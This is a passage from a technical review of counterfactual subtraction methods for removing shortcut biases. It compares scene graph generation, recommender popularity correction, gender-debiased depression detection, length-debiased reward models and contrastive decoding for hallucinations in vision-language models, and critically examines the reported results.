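Last-layer retraining is closer to subtraction in the compute it needs. It refits only the final layer of an existing network, normally on a small held-out set in which the groups are equally common. Subtraction shifts each label's score by an amount that depends only on the shortcut, but a new final layer can also give more weight to useful features that the old one underweighted. However, retraining requires access to the network's internal features, and group labels to balance the data.

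*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) doesn't need those labels. It collects held-out examples from different classes that the network assigns to the same class, then searches for features they share that are enough to produce that prediction. These features can't define the class, since they also occur in examples of other classes. The method then refits the final layer to stay accurate on the full input but do badly when given only these features.

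### Fitting the score instead of the label

A bias-only model learns to predict the label, so its output can't reflect how much the full model uses the shortcut. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) studies a correction that avoids this problem and still needs no retraining. The correction fits a regression that predicts the full model's score from surface features, such as length and word overlap, and subtracts the predicted part from the score.

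In the two-feature example from the discussion of strength, the shortcut contributes 2.20 to an accurate full model's log-odds and the real feature contributes 1.10, and the two point to the same label in 70% of the training inputs. When the shortcut favours a label, the full model's average score for that label is 2.20 + 0.4 · 1.10 = 2.64. If the full model ignores the shortcut, the average is only 0.44. Subtracting the average leaves the real feature's ±1.10 minus 0.44 in both cases, so the prediction always follows the real feature. If the full model ignores the shortcut, subtracting a label-trained model at a strength of 1 would instead make the prediction go against the shortcut.

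The regression removes 0.44 too much, because an accurate score will correlate with anything that predicts the label. On data like the training data, accuracy also falls from 90% to 75% when the full model had been using the shortcut. Weon and Kang found this kind of loss in practice, in language inference and question answering. The correction brought scores closer to the true labels on examples where a surface-only predictor was wrong, but in every setting where it did so, scores agreed less with the labels over the full dataset. They recommend reporting the corrected score next to the original as a check on what the model relies on, and never replacing the original with it.

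## Does it work for images, recommendations and reward models?

In fact-checking and visual question answering, the shortcut comes largely from how people happened to write the claims or questions. In other applications, the subtracted feature may carry real information. Some products are popular because they are good, surveys find more depression among women than among men, and a longer step in a solution sometimes explains more. So we have to ask whether a feature's influence should be removed, as well as whether the subtraction removes it.

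### Relations between objects in a picture

Scene graphs describe a picture through relations such as "person riding bike". In Visual Genome, the standard dataset, "on" and "has" are far more common than "parked on" or "laying on", partly because annotators prefer short, general words. Given the objects, a program that uses only how often each relation occurs between two kinds of object finds 62.2% of the labelled relations. *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network that also uses the picture finds 67.9%.

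Their networks predict a relation from three inputs: the visual features of the two objects (x), the objects' labels (z) and the region of the picture around both (v). They don't train a separate bias-only model. At test time they run the network twice, the second time with the average features of the training set, x̄, in place of the objects' own. The score for each relation is

S = Y(x, z, v) − Y(x̄, z, v).

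In the second run, the network still receives the labels "dog" and "surfboard" and the surrounding region, but not the dog's straight legs. In causal terms, S is the total direct effect of the objects' appearance.

The simpler of the two fusion rules adds the contributions of x (appearance), z (labels) and v (region), so the label and region terms cancel in the subtraction, as the question score does in visual question answering under plain addition. This leaves the appearance branch's output minus its output for average objects, which is equivalent to dropping the other two branches and subtracting a reference output. In MOTIFS, the main network, the cancellation is incomplete because the labels also feed into the appearance branch.

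The results depend heavily on the measure. Ordinary recall is the share of labelled relations that appear among a model's 100 most confident guesses for a picture. Mean recall is the average of that share across the 50 relation types, with each type counted equally. If a test set has 900 cases of "on" and 100 of "parked on", a model that always answers "on" has an ordinary recall of 90% and a mean recall of 50%. A model that gets 60% of each right scores 60% on both, so its ordinary recall is much worse but its mean recall is better.

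The table gives results for MOTIFS with the additive rule. "New combinations" are triples of object, relation and object that never occur in training.

| Recall (%) | Objects given: ordinary | Objects given: mean | Objects detected: ordinary | Objects detected: mean | New combinations, given | New combinations, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9 | 15.8 | 36.9 | 6.8 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
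| Reweighting in training | 61.7 | 21.9 | 29.3 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Resampling in training | 66.7 | 20.0 | 35.4 | 9.7 | 14.3 | 0.3 |
| Appearance branch alone | 66.9 | 17.6 | 36.7 | 8.1 | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| Subtraction, labels also averaged | 51.7 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 9.6 | 18.1 | 1.8 |
| Subtraction | 51.4 | 29.1 | 20.3 | 9.8 | 18.2 | 2.9 |

When the objects are given, the subtraction nearly doubles mean recall but lowers ordinary recall by 16.5 points. Dropping the two context branches accounts for only one point of that loss and less than two points of the gain in mean recall, but for most of the improvement on new combinations. Nearly all the remaining gain and loss comes from subtracting the reference output, which mainly corrects for how common each relation is.

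The fifth row supports this reading. Its second run also averages the labels, so the subtraction removes only what Tang and colleagues call the general bias of the dataset. It leaves the preference that comes from seeing the particular labels "dog" and "surfboard", which the method was designed to remove. Even so, mean recall with the objects given is practically the same as for the full version. The full version has a clearer advantage on new combinations when the network has to detect the objects itself.

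*A Causal Adjustment Module for Debiasing Scene Graph Generation* (2025) reports that ordinary logit adjustment, which adjusts each relation by its frequency, has almost no effect on the bias. It attributes this to some pairs of objects being far more common than others within each relation, and it computes a separate adjustment for every triple. Another possible reason is the mismatch between label counts and what a network learns, which *Prior2Posterior* describes.

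When the network has to detect the objects, resampling looks like the better choice on the two main measures. It reaches almost the same mean recall as subtraction and keeps 15 more points of ordinary recall. *Iterative Scene Graph Generation* (2022) warns that a single network can trade one measure for the other and proposes reporting their harmonic mean. With the objects given, the harmonic mean is 37.2 for subtraction and 25.6 for no correction. With detected objects, it is 13.2 for subtraction, 11.5 for no correction and 15.2 for resampling. But resampling gains almost nothing on new combinations.

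Tang and colleagues argue that much of the lost recall isn't a real loss. Most of the answers that became "wrong" had been common relations, and the subtraction replaced many of them with more specific ones, such as "standing on" for "on". If the dog is standing on the surfboard, the scoring penalises a better answer. They support this with a test that isn't designed to favour rare relations, in which they used scene graphs to find the picture that matches a caption among 1,000 candidates. The share of captions with the right picture in the top 100 rose from 39.9% to 53.6%, compared with 43.6% for resampling. They also admit that the method uses action words too often. In one picture it labels a pole as "holding" a sign, where "on" would be more natural.

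The rarest relations hardly benefit. *Learning Structured Representations of Visual Scenes* (2022) splits the relations by frequency and finds that MOTIFS with subtraction, given the objects, recovers 46.3% of the common relations, 34.9% of the moderately common ones and 0.1% of the rarest. Even under a looser rule that allows several guesses for each pair of objects, it recovers only 5.3% of the rarest. Removing a network's preference for "on" can't reveal much about a relation if the network learned almost nothing about it from a handful of examples. *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation using Predicate Similarities* (2022) adds the same subtraction to a different debiasing method and finds that recall on the most common relations drops significantly in every setting.

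### Popular items

A recommender system learns from past clicks which items each user is likely to choose. A few items receive most of the clicks, and the trained system tends to recommend those items even more often than people choose them. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020) treat popularity as the shortcut in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*. Their method, MACR, adds two branches to an ordinary recommender. One receives only the item and learns how often people click on it, while the other receives only the user and learns how readily that person clicks on anything.

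Write k for the ordinary recommender's match score, and i and u for the scores of the item and user branches. In training, the three combine to k · σ(i) · σ(u). At test time the score is

k · σ(i) · σ(u) − c · σ(i) · σ(u) = (k − c) · σ(i) · σ(u).

This is the formula for RUBi with subtraction, where c is the reference value of the match score. σ(u) is the same positive number for every item ranked for a given user, so it can't change their order, although Wei and colleagues write that the user branch makes the correction larger for people who click easily. The user branch can help only through its effect on training, and leaving it out lowers the hit rate on one dataset from 14.0% to 13.7%.

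As with RUBi, whether the shortcut helps or hurts depends on c. Suppose a niche item has a match score of 5 and σ(i) = 0.6, while a popular item has a match score of 4 and σ(i) = 0.9. With c = 0, the popular item wins by 3.6 to 3.0, although it suits the user less. With c = 3, the niche item wins by 1.2 to 0.9. Now swap the match scores, so that the popular item suits the user better. It wins with c = 3 but loses with c = 10, where it scores −4.5 against −3.6. Above a certain value of c, the correction ranks the popular item lower even though it is the better match.

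LightGCN, a recommender that passes information along the network of users and items, did best on the news dataset Adressa when c was about 29. If most match scores were below 29, popularity counted against most items.

Wei and colleagues test on data in which every item occurs equally often. This is sensible because an ordinary test set can't show whether a system has learned anything about individual taste. *Connecting User and Item Perspectives in Popularity Debiasing for Collaborative Recommendation* (2020) found that recommending the most popular items to everybody is highly competitive on such a test set, especially for films.

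The table gives the hit rate for LightGCN, which is the share of users who had chosen at least one of the 20 items recommended to them. The method in the second row trains with a bias term for each item and drops it at test time. DICE learns separate representations for a user's interest and for popularity.

| Hit rate (%) | Adressa | Globo | MovieLens | Yelp | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
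| No correction | 12.3 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 17.2 |
| Item bias dropped at test time | 13.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 17.8 |
| Reweighting by popularity | 13.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 17.4 |
| DICE | 14.1 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 18.5 |
| MACR | 15.8 | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.8 | 25.4 |

These gains are very large, and subtracting does far better than dropping an item bias. But MACR also has a tunable subtraction strength, and the validation data appear to be balanced in the same way as the test data. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Incorporating Bias-aware Margins into Contrastive Loss for Collaborative Filtering*, because in practice nobody knows in advance that users will choose all items equally often.

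The best evidence that MACR does more than demote popular items comes from Adressa. MACR recommended the most popular items less often than the uncorrected systems, but the share of interested users who received them rose more than for any other group. The uncorrected systems had apparently been recommending these items to the wrong people. The least popular items improved only a little, which Wei and colleagues attribute to how rarely they occur in training.

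They don't report results on ordinary test data. Zhang and colleagues write that most debiasing strategies, including causal ones, improve results for unpopular items by worsening them for popular ones, and that overall accuracy falls. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions* (2022), which proposes its own subtraction at inference, finds MACR competitive but inconsistent across datasets.

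Zhang and colleagues use a popularity-only model during training rather than at inference. Its only inputs are how many items the user has chosen before and how many people have chosen the item. When this model predicts a choice badly, the loss requires the main model to separate the chosen item from the others by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues report better results than MACR and other methods on both balanced and ordinary tests.

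### Popularity and quality

Wei and colleagues say some items get more clicks for several reasons, including how often the system displays them, word of mouth, sales campaigns and the quality of the item. The item branch has no data on these causes and learns only a single number that predicts clicks, so a news article that thousands of people read because it was well reported gets the same correction as one that sat at the top of the page all day. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the other causes of a click because they lack data on them.

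A balanced test can't detect this mistake. If most people prefer one film to another, the first film should appear more often among future choices, but the test includes both equally often. A system therefore gets no credit for using a film's general appeal.

The match score may retain some information about quality, since good items suit many users, but the formula doesn't guarantee this because the item branch and the match score are trained on the same clicks. Separating quality from exposure would require knowing which items the system showed to each user, or showing some items at random. Without such data, choosing c is partly a decision about how far to treat popularity as a sign of quality. A shop that wants to help customers find obscure books might choose a high value, while a newspaper recommending the day's most important article should probably choose a low one.

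### Items that look right

In *CausalRec*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2021) try to remove the effect of an item's looks on recommendations. In their example, a customer who wants a white cotton T-shirt clicks on several white T-shirts made of other materials because they all look right in the pictures, and the system records every click as a preference.

VBPR, an established recommender for items with pictures, adds a score for looks to the usual match score. When Qiu and colleagues apply the subtraction to it, the looks term cancels completely. The terms for the reference item are the same for every candidate, so the ranking is what one would get by deleting the picture from the formula. They point this out themselves, and since customers do care about looks, they design a new model that multiplies its parts instead:

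score = M · N, where M is how well the item suits the user, partly judged from the picture, and N is the direct appeal of its looks.

At test time they subtract λ · M* · N, where M* is the match for a reference item and λ is the subtraction strength. The result is (M − λM*) · N, which is MACR's formula with looks in place of popularity. Attractive looks raise an item's score if its match M is above λM* and lower it if M is below.

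On eight categories of Amazon products, CausalRec's top-50 hit rate is 6.5% to 54.5% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best of three rivals. For toys, it is 10.2%, compared with 6.6% for the best rival. Part of this gain comes from the new architecture, because none of the rivals multiplies its parts in this way. Qiu and colleagues also test CausalRec and VBPR with and without the subtraction, and find that it consistently improves both. Accuracy on the four categories they examined rose as λ approached 1 and fell sharply when λ was too large.

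These test data have the same visual bias as the training data, according to a footnote in the paper. The improvement is hard to interpret because subtracting should lower an accurate model's score on such data. The gain suggests that the full model gave looks too much weight even for predicting biased choices. On baby products, VBPR's hit rate was 7.3%, compared with 9.8% for a recommender that uses no pictures, so removing the looks term could help there simply by undoing a bad fit. The results don't show whether customers end up with shirts made of the right material. Testing that would require data on returns or ratings.

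### Gender and depression

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* works with recorded interviews in which a virtual interviewer talks to volunteers. The labels come from a questionnaire that the volunteers fill in about their own symptoms. One branch receives only the speaker's gender and produces a score g for each label. The other receives the voice and the gender and produces f. The test score is

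log σ(g + f) − log σ(g + ε),

where ε is a learned constant that stands for absent input. This is the sum fusion rule from counterfactual VQA, without an image branch.

In the training data, 24 of 63 women (38%) and 19 of 79 men (24%) have depression. In the test data the rates are almost equal, at 7 of 24 women (29%) and 7 of 23 men (30%), so the test set happens to be shifted.

Accuracy rises from 68.1% to 70.2% with one speech network and from 80.9% to 83.0% with another. The test includes 47 people, so each gain amounts to one more person classified correctly. The gap in accuracy between women and men narrows from 2.9 to 1.3 points with the first network and from 3.4 to 0.7 points with the second. The paper doesn't list individual predictions, but its accuracies, F1 scores and ratios together imply the following counts.

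| | Depressed women found (of 7) | Healthy women flagged (of 17) | Depressed men found (of 7) | Healthy men flagged (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| First network, subtraction | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Second network | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Second network, subtraction | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The first network detects seven of the fourteen depressed people both before and after the correction. After the correction, it detects two more depressed men and two fewer depressed women, and some of the false alarms move from women to men. It still classifies 16 men correctly, and accuracy rises only because it classifies one more woman correctly. The second network shows the same pattern, with one more depressed person detected in total.

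This is roughly equivalent to requiring stronger evidence to flag a woman and weaker evidence to flag a man, because a bias-only branch whose input has two values can supply only two corrections. The subtraction is therefore much like using separate thresholds for women and men, which the paper criticises for correcting only the final output and leaving the model's biased representation unchanged. The joint training may also have changed the representation, but the results don't separate its effect from that of the subtraction.

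The correction also overshoots. Before the subtraction, the first network flagged women 2.6 times as often as men. Afterwards it flagged men 1.4 times as often as women, although the two groups have nearly the same rate of depression in this test. A network trained on equal numbers of women and men almost exactly matched the true ratio, but it classified two fewer people correctly than the corrected network did.

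Gender is less clearly a shortcut than the paper suggests. The paper calls the link between gender and depression spurious, yet it cites epidemiological studies in which women have depression at about twice the rate of men. If that difference also holds among the people a clinic screens, gender is evidence about depression, and by Bayes' rule the estimate should use it. Suppose a voice recording doubles the odds of depression. Starting from the training rates, the probability is 55% for a woman and 39% for a man. A system that ignores gender and starts from the overall rate gives both 46%, which is too low for the woman and too high for the man. The test set doesn't reveal these errors because women and men in it have equal rates of depression.

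There are still arguments for removing the difference. The recorded rates may themselves be biased, since the labels rely on self-reports and some researchers suspect that men under-report their symptoms. Careful clinical interviews could test this. A health service might also decide that healthy women shouldn't get more false alarms than healthy men, whatever the base rates, but that is a question of fairness that no measurement of a direct effect can settle.

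### Length in reward models

Developers use reward models to choose between a language model's answers or to train it further. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that score each step of a maths solution as correct or incorrect. Lengthening the steps, by repeating them or having a language model pad them out, raised their scores even though the mathematics was the same.

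Their bias-only model is a small language model called the bias estimator. It receives the same step with random noise added to the numbers that stand for its words. The noise scrambles the meaning but leaves the length intact. During joint training, one term in the loss pushes the estimator's output b to correlate with length, and another pushes the reward model's own score r not to. A further term fits the product r · σ(b) to the labels. At test time the score is

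r · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − α · length = (r − c) · σ(b) − α · length.

The first part has the same form as in MACR and CausalRec, but here r always lies between 0 and 1, and Zheng and colleagues recommend a c of about 1.1. The factor r − c is then negative for every step, so a higher output from the estimator always lowers the score, especially for steps that already look wrong. If σ(b) rises from 0.3 to 0.5, a step with r = 0.9 loses 0.04 and a step with r = 0.2 loses 0.18.

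The main test used eight solutions to each problem and a lengthened copy of each. The reward model then picked one of the sixteen. The table shows how often the chosen solution was right, and its length in tokens, for solutions by Llama-3-70B. The product-of-experts method, from earlier work on reward models, combines a model of quality with a model of length during training.

| | MATH500 (%) | Length | GSM-Plus (%) | Length |
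|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44.8 | 556 | 71.0 | 325 |
| Length penalty only | 44.8 | 495 | 71.5 | 300 |
| Product of experts | 45.8 | 436 | 72.5 | 303 |
| Estimator only, trained separately | 44.8 | 525 | 71.5 | 304 |
| Estimator trained separately, with penalty | 48.0 | 370 | 72.1 | 259 |
| Estimator trained jointly, no penalty | 48.2 | 495 | 73.2 | 237 |
| CoLD (estimator trained jointly, with penalty) | 49.2 | 313 | 73.8 | 203 |

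The fourth row is the closest to plain subtraction of a separately trained model, and it shows no improvement on MATH500. With solutions from two smaller models, this version gained one point on MATH500 for one model and lost 0.6 for the other. The improvement with Llama's solutions comes from adding the length penalty or training jointly, and joint training also changes the reward model. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained with the estimator but used without it, so it is unclear how much the subtraction adds to the training.

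The lengthened copies also exaggerate the problem. A reward model that prefers long steps will often pick a padded copy, so CoLD can make the chosen solutions much shorter just by picking the original. The effect on accuracy is more informative, because a copy is meant to be correct exactly when its original is. Annotators checked 300 pairs and found that the rewriting had preserved the meaning in about 95% of them. On ProcessBench, a standard test of finding the first mistake in a solution, CoLD scored 60.9 on average, compared with 56.5 for a reward model of the same size that another group trained on the same human-labelled data.

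Length also carries some real signal here, since Zheng and colleagues note that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. In their best setting, the length penalty is only 0.01 per 100 tokens. A penalty a hundred times as large lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 49.2% to 42.4%, below that of the uncorrected model.

Two methods from 2024 handle length in ways that correspond to dropping a branch. *ODIN*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, gives a reward model two outputs and trains one to follow length and the other to be independent of it. It discards the length output before using the reward to train a language model. The CoLD experiments lack a comparison with this approach. ODIN needs no value for c, so it can't over-subtract, but it relies entirely on training to move the effect of length into the discarded output.

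Length-controlled AlpacaEval, by Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, corrects for answer length in a ranking of language models. The ranking is based on another model's judgements of pairs of answers. The method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with one term for the difference in length between the two answers, and then predicts the verdicts with that term set to zero. Because the terms add up on the logit scale, this is the same as subtracting the length term at a strength of 1. Like the correction Weon and Kang studied, the regression fits the judge's own verdicts, so the size of the length term reflects how much this particular judge favours length. If the judge prefers some longer answers because they contain more, the correction removes part of that preference too.

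Training a language model on a corrected reward is a harder test than choosing among sixteen finished solutions, because training keeps pushing the model towards whatever raises the score. Zheng and colleagues tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and report higher accuracy and shorter answers than with the uncorrected reward. They measured only accuracy and length, so they would have missed a shift towards some other superficial feature that left both unchanged. The formula also seems to let a model avoid much of the penalty by splitting one long step into several short ones, without writing any less. This is because CoLD corrects each step separately and, when comparing solutions, scores each solution by its worst step.

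## Does it work in large language and vision-language models?

With large language models and vision-language models, researchers usually run the same model twice, once with the full input and once with the evidence removed or damaged, and subtract the second output from the first. The second run replaces a separately trained bias-only model, so the method needs no training data and works on any model whose logits the user can read.

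Using a single network also answers part of the causal objection to separately trained classifiers, because the difference between the two runs is the effect of changing that network's input. But this difference doesn't show how much the first run relied on a shortcut, because a model may use general expectations only when its input lacks more useful information.

### Text-only forerunners

A language model asked to sort news stories by topic may assign too much probability to one topic regardless of the story. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) measures this bias by replacing the story with a meaningless text such as "N/A". Its method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability under the meaningless text and rescales the results. This is the same as subtracting the meaningless text's log-probabilities at a strength of 1.

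Calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on the news dataset AGNews from 43.9% to 73.9% with no examples in the prompt, and from 61.0% to 85.9% with four. With four examples, it also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across different choices of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. AGNews has four equally common topics, so favoring a topic regardless of the story can only lower accuracy.

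*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) applies subtraction to each word of a generated text. It runs a strong "expert" model alongside a weaker "amateur" and scores each candidate word by log p(expert) − log p(amateur). This score can be highest for an implausible word to which both models assign very low probability, so the method first discards every word whose probability under the expert is too low.

### Visual contrastive decoding

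Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, an error known as object hallucination. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, attribute much of it to language habits and to objects that often appear together in the training pictures. Their amateur is the same model looking at a noisy copy of the picture. For each new word, the method samples from

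softmax[(1 + α) · F − α · B],

where F is the logits with the original picture and B the logits with the noisy one. They set α to 1, a subtraction strength of one half.

They chose noise because it seems to bring out the bias. As noise was added to a picture of a black banana among other fruit, a model gave less probability to "black" and more to "yellow" and "green". Models given noisy pictures also more often named common objects and objects that usually appear with those in the picture.

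Tang and colleagues (2026) equate the difference F − B with the total indirect effect in counterfactual VQA, but leave out the fused branch because a large vision-language model has no separate one. They treat the words generated so far as part of the question, so the method repeats the calculation for each new word.

The subtraction would also penalise grammar and common sense, since the model still has both when the picture is noisy. Leng and colleagues therefore adopt the filter from contrastive decoding, the *adaptive plausibility constraint*. It keeps a word only if

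p(word | original picture) ≥ β · p(most likely word | original picture).

They set β to 0.1. At β = 0 the constraint removes nothing, and at β = 1 only the most likely word remains.

The constraint doesn't prevent every overcorrection. Suppose the bananas are yellow and the model favours "yellow" over "black" by 9 to 1 with the clear picture and by 99 to 1 with the noisy one. At α = 1, the new odds are 9² to 99, or 0.82 to 1, so "black" becomes the more likely answer. The constraint doesn't remove "black", because its 10% probability with the clear picture is just over a tenth of the 90% for "yellow". If noise makes a model rely more on language habits, as Leng and colleagues found, the noisy run overstates how much the model relied on them with the clear picture.

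### What raised the scores on POPE?

The main test for these methods is POPE, a set of 27,000 questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about pictures from COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. Half of the questions are about objects that are in the picture. The absent objects in the other half are chosen at random, from the most common objects, or, in the "adversarial" version, from objects that tend to appear with those in the picture. Leng and colleagues report gains of up to 7.4 points in F1.

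Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that such gains have two causes unrelated to better use of the picture. One is a shift towards answering "yes". LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a widely used open model, answered "yes" to 39.2% of the questions about randomly chosen COCO objects with the original pictures, but to 28.2% with noisy ones. Subtracting the noisy run therefore pushes the answer towards "yes". This helps when the model answers "yes" too rarely, but on the adversarial GQA questions, where it already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

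To test this explanation, they tried two ways of getting more "yes" answers without a second picture. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows their results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on COCO. All four rows use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word.

| | Random objects: accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | Adversarial objects: accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) |
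|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.1 | 39.2 | 83.6 | 42.6 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6 | 46.4 | 81.9 | 53.1 |
| Prompt asks for "yes" | 87.6 | 40.2 | 83.7 | 44.0 |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.6 | 50.1 |

Answering "yes" whenever the model is nearly undecided beats the subtraction in both versions. A model that answers "yes" to only 39% of the questions on a balanced test does so too rarely for that test, so correcting it is reasonable. But changing the threshold can do this without a second run, and the best threshold depends on how often the objects are present.

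The other cause is the decoding method. Leng and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability. Sampling adds avoidable errors on yes/no questions. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% when asked about a phone that isn't there. Greedy decoding always gets this right, while sampling gets it wrong 8.8% of the time. The plausibility constraint removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so sampling gives the same answer as greedy decoding.

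Yin and colleagues applied the constraint alone to three models on GQA. It raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points in all nine combinations of model and question type, with an average of 1.4. Visual contrastive decoding, which includes the constraint, raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points and did better than the constraint alone in every combination. The constraint therefore accounts for about 70% of the average gain from contrastive decoding, although they write that it accounts for nearly all of it.

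Even the remaining 0.6 points might not come from the picture. If the noisy run gave "yes" and "no" equal logits, it would carry no information, but the formula at α = 1 would still double the gap between their logits. In the phone example, this would cut the chance of a wrong "yes" from 8.8% to 0.9% even without the constraint. Greedy decoding improves accuracy far more than visual contrastive decoding does. On the adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 75.1% with sampling, 76.4% with sampling and visual contrastive decoding, and 80.9% with plain greedy decoding.

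### Does the correction depend on the error?

A July 2026 study, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tests whether the subtraction responds to hallucinations. It runs LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO pictures and examines the cases where the model answers "yes". The object is absent in 257 of these cases and present in 3,453. A useful correction should push the hallucinated answers towards "no" more strongly than the correct ones.

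The study tests visual contrastive decoding and two other methods, all at α = 1. Instruction contrastive decoding adds a misleading instruction to the prompt for the second run. Self-introspective decoding keeps only the least informative parts of the picture in the second run. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a stronger push towards "no" than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 means the push is unrelated to hallucination. The shifts are in log-odds, and positive values favour "yes".

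| | Ranking score | Mean shift, hallucinations | Mean shift, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 |

Visual contrastive decoding moves 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes", and its ranking score is indistinguishable from chance. The test could have detected a useful signal, since a correction built from a probe (a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the object is present) scored 0.885. The test would also have detected a selective component 24 times smaller than the method's average shift.

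The model contains the information needed for a good correction. From layer 8 of 32, a probe can detect whether the object is present, whereas the shift caused by the noisy picture peaks at layer 19 and is mostly undone by later layers. According to the study, the correction fails because the second run also retains information about whether the object is there, so the subtraction cancels much of it. This explanation fits the misleading instruction best, since that method leaves the picture intact.

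The results are less damaging for self-introspective decoding, which favours correct answers over hallucinations by 1.5 log-odds on average. The study dismisses this difference because whether an answer is a hallucination explains less than 3% of the variation in how much the method shifts the log-odds. But only 7% of the "yes" answers are hallucinations, so this figure would normally be only about 3% even if the shift ranked a random correct answer above a random hallucination about 69% of the time.

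A second control replaces the subtraction with one constant, added to the log-odds of "yes" for all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for visual contrastive decoding and 85.89% for self-introspective decoding. This comparison somewhat favours the constant, because it was chosen using the test answers and the other methods received no such adjustment.

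A fairer version uses each method's own average shift as the constant. This raised accuracy to 86.48% for visual contrastive decoding and 86.43% for self-introspective decoding. For these two methods, the differences in the shift between questions, which are supposed to carry the information about the picture, had lowered accuracy. For instruction contrastive decoding, removing those differences lowered accuracy by 0.11 points.

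### Captions

A yes/no test could miss benefits that appear when a model writes freely. For captions, the usual measure is the share that mention at least one object absent from the picture. The same study gives these figures for 500 COCO pictures, with β = 0.1 wherever the constraint applies:

| Captions with an invented object (%) | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
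| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Visual contrastive decoding already includes the constraint, so comparing the second and third rows shows what the subtraction adds. The subtraction makes all three models worse. Self-introspective decoding improves on the constraint for LLaVA but not for the other two, and greedy decoding is best for all three. Yin and colleagues found the same problem when they used greedy decoding instead of sampling. Visual contrastive decoding raised the share of captions with invented objects from 21.6% to 25.4%, and it lowered LLaVA's scores on the other captioning and general tests they tried.

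The study attributes the constraint's benefit to its similarity to greedy decoding. With LLaVA at β = 0.1, a constrained answer's vocabulary overlap is 0.405 with the greedy answer and 0.314 with an ordinary sampled answer. But answers sampled without the constraint are also closer to the greedy answer (0.339) than to an ordinary sampled answer (0.279), so this comparison gives little support to the explanation at the default setting, and the caption scores are better evidence.

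Another control replaces the contrastive shift with random noise of the same mean and spread. With LLaVA, 51.4% of captions then contain an invented object, compared with 57.2% for the real visual contrast. If every word at a given step gets the same random number, the noise doesn't change the probabilities, and the control applies only the constraint. Either way, the real contrast does worse than a substitute that contains no information about the picture.

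The study also reports that all three methods raise the logits of hallucinated object words more often than they lower them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the count covers only words the model wrote, and the model is more likely to write a word if the subtraction raised its logit. Second, raising every candidate word's logit by the same amount doesn't change the output probabilities, so what matters is whether the logits of real object words rise more than those of hallucinated ones.

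Among the ten most likely words at each step, self-introspective decoding with LLaVA raises the logits of real objects by 0.51 on average and lowers those of invented objects by 0.19. It also favours real objects with the other two models. With visual contrastive decoding, the average changes for real and invented objects differ by less than 0.1 in all three models, and in two of them the difference favours invented objects.

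### Replies to the criticism

*CONCOR*, from November 2026, accepts much of the criticism but finds that the methods differ. On yes/no questions, its uncorrected model recognises 74.36% of the objects that are present and wrongly reports 8.11% of those that are absent. Visual contrastive decoding raises both figures, to 76.64% and 10.36%, as a shift towards "yes" would. AvisC builds its second run by altering the picture's internal representation according to the model's attention. It improves on the uncorrected model in both respects, with 76.02% and 7.04%, which a change of threshold alone could not do.

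Overall accuracy is misleading because self-introspective decoding scores highest, at 84.70% against 84.49% for AvisC, even though it reports more objects that are not in the image than the uncorrected model does.

*CONCOR* measures the subtraction itself using 2,000 COCO pictures, each with a question about which of five objects it shows. Some of the wrong options often occur alongside the objects in the picture, while others are unrelated to the scene. The score compares how much the subtraction raises the correct options with how much it raises the wrong ones, at a fixed point in the answer and before any filter is applied. Some methods consistently favour objects that are present, while others make large changes that also introduce errors. This difference helps explain why a higher subtraction strength improves some methods and harms others.

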